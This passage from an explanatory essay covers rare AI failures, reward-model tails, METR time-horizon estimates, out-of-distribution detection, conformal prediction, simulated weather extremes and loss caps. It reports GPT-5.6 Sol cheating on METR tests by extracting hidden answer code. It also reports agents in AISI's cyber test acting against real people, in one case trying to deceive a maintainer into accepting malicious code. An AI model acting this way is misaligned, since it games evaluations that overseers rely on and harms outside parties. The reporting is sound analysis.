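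Like a test of 10,000 queries, a sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss a response that occurs once in a million, so the researchers also used an optimiser to search for text with an extreme reward. The best text it found scored only a few points above average and was extraordinarily improbable under the chat model. A model that produced this text in 1% of its responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model. This is good evidence against an easily reached heavy tail in Starling. But the search covered almost none of the more than 10^2000 possible texts of that length, and the result may not hold for other reward models.

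Light tails alone do not make a reward safe. In earlier experiments, too much optimisation lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are not independent. They give an example with no heavy tails. Quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest rewards go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for high reward leaves average quality unchanged.

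### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

A faulty score can also distort a test of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five take 16 hours or longer.

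Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model completes three of them, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. If it completes all five, its true rate could still be as low as 55%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can only put an upper limit on a model's ability if the model fails some tasks. For tasks longer than any in the test, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length, much as an estimate of an unprecedented flood depends on the assumed tail of the distribution.

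By February 2026 the best models had reached this range. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. Small choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, recent models' estimated time horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

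In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model released that summer, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts, and an interval for sampling error does not account for that choice.

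| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which left little data for fitting the curve. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on OpenAI's own benchmark results and the long-term trend.

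The conversion from human time to difficulty is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes this easier range may not continue at the same speed through longer tasks.

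METR has since tested models on far longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measured capabilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

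### Test tasks and real work

Longer tasks would not remove the difference between a test suite and real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses several differences that METR itself had listed: the tasks involve no other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. The last of these matters most for rare failures, because an agent that occasionally deletes the wrong file may do well on tasks where it can start again.

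OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents working alone on the company's own research tasks rose rapidly between March and October, from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. By that measure, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was still below about four hours, whereas a model released in February had reached 12 hours on METR's suite. Naam concludes that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. The figures support this for OpenAI's work, though OpenAI estimated the task lengths itself, and success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

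Neither measure covers rare failures, and as with ARC-AGI-3, even a perfect score would not rule them out or show what they cost.

### Unsanctioned actions in a British cyber test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found potentially harmful failures while measuring something else. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the test, against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

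The test conditions were unlike ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution seem impossible. The mistake doesn't explain every case, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

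Experts interpret the incident differently in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasizes the role of the people who asked a system to hack and gave it the means. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research company Apollo Research, is more worried that similar behaviour keeps appearing in models from several developers, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both points seem right. The setup made the behaviour much more likely, but AISI had not expected it to go so far.

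Ten runs in 122 is 8%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used. If they had been independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. The rate also differed greatly between models. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such actions in 44 runs combined, which is compatible with an average rate of up to about 7%.

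Researchers also cannot apply the 8% rate to ordinary use, as the method of Jones and colleagues would require, because the test conditions were deliberately different. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower and still matter. If it were 10,000 times lower, a service with a million similar agent runs a day would still have about eight that showed the behavior.

The count of 19 is an even poorer guide to severity. AISI explains that the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent and were not separate incidents. Dividing the same activity into smaller steps would have raised the count without adding danger. The possible consequences of the actions also differed greatly. A message that its recipient ignores does almost no harm, while malicious code in a popular project can reach everyone who installs it. Suppose 18 of the actions could each have caused a loss of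 1 and the other a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then about 527. Removing the most harmful action would lower the average to 1 but reduce the count only from 19 to 18.

According to AISI, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant, so the absence of recorded harm doesn't show that the risk is small. An average of the actual losses would be close to zero and wouldn't reflect how narrow those margins were.

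## Tests of safeguards: detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting losses

In AISI's cyber test, the malicious code did no known harm because a software maintainer read and rejected it. Few systems can have a careful person check every output, so developers rely on automatic warnings, wider error margins and simulated examples of rare events. Where these are unreliable, developers rely on limiting the damage a wrong prediction can cause.

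### Confidence scores and distance scores

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability from the softmax function. If a classifier gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 45%, the score is 0.55, and a detector that requires at least 0.7 raises an alarm.

A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training data, usually by comparing features from the network's last hidden layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, which allows for the way features vary together:

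d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the input's list of features, μ is the average of the training features, and Σ is their covariance matrix. For the two weather stations with a correlation of 0.9, readings of (+1.5, +1.5) have a distance of 1.5, while (+1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7. With several classes, the detector uses the distance to the nearest class average.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that both scores measure something other than unfamiliarity. A confidence score measures doubt about which known class is correct. A blurred photograph of a cat may get a low score although cats are familiar, and a cat–dog classifier may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the picture contains features that distinguish dogs from cats. A distance score works only if the network has learned features that distinguish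 the unfamiliar input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and developers don't have examples of inputs they don't anticipate. The best features for detecting one set of images also made detection worse on others.

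Benchmark results depend greatly on how unfamiliar the inputs are. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near-OOD images, which show new classes similar to the known ones, from far-OOD images, which differ greatly in content or style. A standard measure, which *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) also uses, sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar images it accepts too. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports these results for a detector built on CLIP:

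| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | near | 61% | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | Textures | far | 18% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 60% | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | far | 0.01% | above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 37% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | far | 0% | 1.00 |

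Li and colleagues' claim that the whole approach is flawed seems too strong for far-OOD images, most of which this detector catches, but it is fair for near-OOD images. The problem is worse when unfamiliar images are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images were unfamiliar in the way that NINCO's are, the detector would catch 39 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

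### A changed relation behind familiar inputs

Confidence and distance scores are calculated from the input and the trained model, without the true outcome. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of scores, however much the outcomes change. In the earlier example of concept shift, where two coefficients swapped, a detector based on these scores would raise alarms no more often after the swap than before.

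More elaborate detectors have the same blind spot if they don't use the new cases' outcomes. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for prior-fitted networks, which are pretrained on millions of artificial tables and can make predictions for a new table without further training. The detector briefly retrains the end of the network to contradict the network's original predictions on a batch of new cases while staying accurate on familiar cases with known outcomes. If the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict and accuracy on the familiar cases falls. If they are very different, the network can do both, so the detector raises an alarm when accuracy on the familiar cases is unusually high.

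On 14 datasets, this detector matched or beat 15 alternatives at catching shifts that harmed accuracy, and it raised fewer false alarms than most of them when shifts were harmless. The proof that it detects shifts covers only very large ones and requires a condition that did not hold on any of the ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They also chose a setting for the main comparison using known examples of shifted data, which a user facing an unknown shift would not have.

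Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for a version of the detector with all settings fixed in advance. With a 5% test level and 99 calibration rounds, it raises an alarm on at most 6% of batches whose inputs come from the original distribution. The same limit applies when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed completely but the input distribution has not, so the detector misses this kind of change in at least 94% of batches.

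Detecting such a change requires knowing the outcomes of some cases, though not necessarily many. Suppose a model is normally 90% accurate, and a hospital investigates whenever it finds more than 15 errors in 100 recent cases. If accuracy is still 90%, the hospital will investigate needlessly about 4% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, it will notice about 87% of the time. However, outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and for a five-year prognosis the hospital must wait five years.

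### The area of applicability

Maps of soil moisture or evaporation often cover the whole world, although most measuring stations are in Europe and North America. In 2021 Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed marking the part of such a map where the model's measured accuracy should still apply, and called this part the model's area of applicability.

*Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (Shi, 2024) describes how to calculate a model's area of applicability. The researcher first puts all input variables on a common scale and weights each by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a new place is its distance from the nearest training point in these weighted variables, divided by the average distance between training points. Places with an index below a cut-off are inside the area of applicability. The cut-off is based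 on the index values of training points held out in cross-validation, so errors inside the area should be similar to the cross-validation errors.

The index depends heavily on the weights given to the variables. Suppose the training points are 2 units apart on average and a new site differs from the nearest one only in temperature, by 3 units. The index is 1.5 if temperature has a weight of 1, but only 0.15 if the weight is 0.1, which makes the site look very familiar. The weights reflect each variable's importance, which is estimated from the training data. If all the training sites are wet, for example, soil moisture may seem unimportant even though it limits evaporation in a desert.

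Shi points out that errors can also be large inside the area, because different types of vegetation can have similar input values but different rates of evaporation. The index works best for mapping where a model has no supporting data, and it can't guarantee accuracy where data exist.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction gives an interval around each prediction instead of accepting or rejecting the input. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days patients will stay. It applies the model to 99 patients who were not in the training data, records the size of each error, and sorts the errors. If a new patient comes from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the recorded errors. If that error is 4 days, the 90%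 interval is the prediction plus or minus 4 days.

This argument needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the tail, but the 90% coverage is an average over patients. An interval that covers 95% of the common nine-tenths of patients and 45% of the remaining tenth still has 90% coverage overall. The argument also does not limit how large the error is in the 10% of cases outside the interval, so with fat-tailed errors, an interval with exactly 90% coverage may exclude most of the expected loss.

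When the inputs shift, the past errors no longer represent the new ones. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for this by giving each past error the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new distribution) / (frequency of x in the old one)

The method also gives the new case a weight and, because its error is unknown, treats that error as infinite. The interval extends to the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. In an experiment using aerofoil noise data with an artificial shift, ordinary intervals contained the true value well under 90% of the time, while weighted intervals did so close to 90% of the time.

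Suppose half of the patients at a new hospital are over 60, compared with 10% at the old one. Each older patient then gets a weight of 5 and each younger one about 0.56. If 10 of the 99 patients recorded at the old hospital are over 60, an older patient at the new hospital carries about 5% of the total weight, and the 90% interval is finite. If only 1% of the old hospital's patients were over 60 and the 99 recorded patients include just one of them, each older patient gets a weight of 50. An older patient at the new hospital then carries a third of the total weight, and the 90% interval is infinite.

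If the old distribution contains nobody over 60, calculating the weight for a new patient over 60 requires dividing by zero. That patient gets all the weight, so the only interval with a guarantee runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. An infinite interval is correct because the recorded errors are compatible with errors of any size among older patients. Capping the weights makes the interval finite but removes the guarantee. Fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the errors doesn't help either, because it extrapolates to larger errors among the same kinds of patient.

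Reweighting also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that no method can correct for a shift without an assumption of this kind, so most of the literature assumes either covariate shift or label shift.

### Simulated extremes

A simulator can supply examples that the record lacks. The researchers at the University of Chicago and New York University who removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data also found that as few as five modelled extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's ability to recognise and predict gray swans, according to a press release from GlobeNewswire (2026).

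The small number is plausible. Five storms that each last five days give 100 examples at six-hour steps, and a model that can already predict how moderate cyclones develop may need few more to predict stronger ones. But 100 examples are only about 0.2% of a 37-year record, so developers may have to give them extra weight in training. That could make the model predict extreme storms too often, so a full test would have to count false alarms as well as hits.

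A physics-based climate model would take too long to produce enough extreme events by simply running until they happen. Reliable estimates for an event that occurs once in 10,000 years would require at least 100,000 simulated years. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) instead start many simulations, stop the unpromising ones at intervals, and continue several slightly altered copies of the promising ones. Suppose an event requires passing three stages, each with a probability of one in ten. If 400 simulations start, about 40 pass the first stage, and making ten copies of each restores the total to 400. Repeating this for the other two stages gives about 400 examples of an event with a probability of one in 1,000, each counting for a thousandth of an original simulation. Running 400 simulations without copying would probably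 produce no examples.

The difficulty is knowing which simulations to continue. Earlier methods chose those that were already hot, which missed heatwaves that develop suddenly. Lancelin and colleagues instead chose using forecasts from a fast AI model, which they trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. With 400 simulations, they correctly estimated the frequency of heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, including those as rare as once in 50,000 years. They could check this because PlaSim needs little enough computing power to be run 50,000 times.

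For the rarest events, the method took roughly a hundredth of the usual computation, though by one measure the reduction for France was only tenfold. The uncertainty ranges from generalized Pareto fits to 400 ordinary simulations also included the right answer, but at return periods of about 10,000 years they were up to four times as wide as the method's.

When the researchers used the AI model alone, it gave wrong frequencies even for events expected every few decades. It was still useful for choosing among PlaSim simulations. Its errors could waste computation, but PlaSim produced every event, so they could not create an impossible heatwave. This seems a better use of an imperfect model than using it to predict the extremes directly.

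In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for a single extreme storm. They started from the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona travelled north to Canada in 2022, and repeatedly made small changes to it that brought a stronger storm to the coast of the eastern United States. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same procedure produced storms stronger than Sandy from four other hurricanes.

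The search gives no probability for these storms. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to the altered Fiona. The storm also depended on a pool of cold air high in the atmosphere that was near or slightly beyond the local record for the time of year. Such a storm can still help test an evacuation plan, but an insurer could not use it to set a price.

A search for the most extreme output can also find errors in the simulator, just as an optimiser can exploit errors in a reward model. This simulator was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Versions with finer grids produced a similar storm of 927 to 929 hPa, which is reassuring, but they share the same basic design and were trained on the same historical data. Hakim and Agrawal want to repeat the test in a conventional high-resolution model.

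All these methods depend on a simulator that is accurate for extreme events. If its strongest winds are 10% too weak and damage grows with the cube of wind speed, damage estimates based on them will be 27% too low, and a model trained on its storms will learn the same error. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that a test on held-back simulations establishes "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth". Lancelin and colleagues did not examine whether PlaSim's heatwaves match real ones.

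The simulations must also separate factors that usually change together. Beucler and colleagues describe an AI model trained on simulated climates with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide. It correctly reproduced a climate with three times as much, including extreme rainfall. But when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, the model's atmosphere warmed fully within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed, and violated the conservation of energy. In the training data, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean. A new version trained partly on simulations that varied the two separately did much better, with about 25% fewer training examples.

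### Hybrid models and fallbacks

A hybrid model adds a learned correction to physical equations. Suppose the true function is x² and a physical model gives 0.9x². A ReLU network trained on [−3, 3] then has to learn only the missing 0.1x². At x = 10, the physical model gives 90 and the network adds about 5, for a total of about 95. The network trained on x² alone predicted 51. The correction still extrapolates badly, but it is a small part of the answer. The hybrid also fails if the physical model fails at x = 10.

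NeuralGCM, the simulator behind the altered Fiona, is a hybrid of this kind that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a network for processes such as cloud formation. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested it by raising sea temperatures everywhere by up to 4°C, in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. They count increases of 3°C and 4°C as out-of-distribution because natural variation from year to year rarely exceeds 2°C in most regions. Average temperature and rainfall responded much as in physics-based models, but warming high in the atmosphere and the circulation of the stratosphere differed. Nobody has observed a world 4°C warmer, so this test measures agreement between models.

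Another type of hybrid corrects the output of a physics-based forecast. In their review, Messori and colleagues cite a network that reduced errors in wind-gust forecasts by 47%, and a combination of methods that reduced temperature errors by 48% and wind errors by 29% in the mountains around the 2022 Winter Olympics. But these corrections are learned from past errors, and Messori and colleagues warn that their skill can decline in extreme or atypical conditions.

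Alternatively, a system can use the AI model in ordinary conditions and switch to a physics-based model or a person in unfamiliar ones, but this requires a reliable trigger. A rule that switches whenever the AI model forecasts a record would have failed for Dubai with FuXi, because FuXi's forecast five days ahead stayed below the local record. The more a model underestimates extremes, the less often this rule triggers a switch.

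Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, build the trigger into the forecasting model. Their model turns random noise into a forecast along a path that is nearly straight for familiar inputs. They also train it on slightly altered inputs that lie just outside the data, and penalise it unless the paths for these bend. A strongly bent path then signals an unfamiliar input. They report near-perfect detection in tests that included temperature forecasts, with almost no extra computation. But the method depends on the altered inputs resembling the unfamiliar ones the model meets in use, and bending the paths outside the data might destroy useful skill there, such as GraphCast's on Dubai.

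The fallback also has to be better than the model it replaces. The evidence favours physics-based models for single-number forecasts of record weather. But for probabilistic forecasts, *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, so switching to a physics-based model at every record might make the forecast worse. The two kinds of model also aren't fully independent, because AI weather models generally get their starting conditions from physics-based systems, as Beucler and colleagues point out. An error in those conditions can spoil both forecasts.

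Human reviewers can serve as a fallback, but they can handle only a limited number of alarms. In the example with 100,000 images, they would have to check about 5,000 alarms to find 39 unfamiliar images, and they would probably become less careful. Alarms can also arrive all at once, as robotaxis' requests for help did when traffic lights went out in San Francisco.

### The fourth quadrant

In 2008 Taleb proposed a way to identify decisions for which no forecast is good enough. His method is based on the tail of the distribution and on whether the loss grows with the size of the event.

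| | The loss depends only on whether the event happens | The loss grows with the size of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Statistics work well | Statistics mostly work |
| Fat tail | Errors do limited harm | The "fourth quadrant": estimates are unreliable |

A fixed bet on whether an earthquake above magnitude 7 will happen this year belongs in the lower left cell. Insuring a city against all earthquake damage belongs in the fourth quadrant. For fourth-quadrant cases, Taleb advises changing the exposure instead of refining the probability, for example by buying insurance, borrowing less or keeping spare capacity. The insurer can set a maximum payment in its contract, even though it can't make earthquakes thin-tailed.

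The effect on the estimate is easy to calculate. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of 1 and a cap of M, the expected loss is

E[min(X, M)] = 1 + (1 − M^(1−α))/(α − 1)

or 1 + ln M if α = 1. With a cap of 100:

| α | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.6 |

Without the cap, a small error in α changes the expected loss several times over, and the insurer could not realistically collect enough data to tell which value is right. The cap narrows the estimates of expected loss to between 3.5 and 5.6, so the insurer can set a sensible price without knowing α precisely. This is the strongest argument for Taleb's advice, and it applies to any system whose owner can limit the damage. For example, a company can restrict an AI agent to reversible actions without first estimating how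 often it will make a disastrous mistake.

The cap has to apply to the total loss, because an insurer with 10,000 policies capped at $100,000 each can still lose $1 billion in one earthquake. The cap also has to remain in force when a large loss occurs. If α is 1 or less, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a court sets the cap aside makes the expected loss infinite again, or as large as the physical limit allows. Insurance moves the loss to another company, which may go bankrupt in the same disaster.

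Limits also sacrifice benefits, sometimes including lives saved. If a regulator capped Waymo's fleet to prevent another citywide blockage and people drove the missing miles themselves, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, going by the company's own figures. Taleb's rule reduces the need for precise probabilities, but the regulator still has to compare those crashes with the harm a blockage could do, which requires some judgement about the tail.

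A safeguard can cause the kind of event it is meant to prevent. Stopping was a sensible response for each robotaxi in San Francisco that encountered a situation it couldn't handle, but together the stopped cars added to the congestion. Loss limits can have a similar effect on funds that hold the same shares, because each fund's sales lower the share price and push the other funds closer to their limits. Tests of a safeguard therefore have to include everyone likely to use it at the same time.
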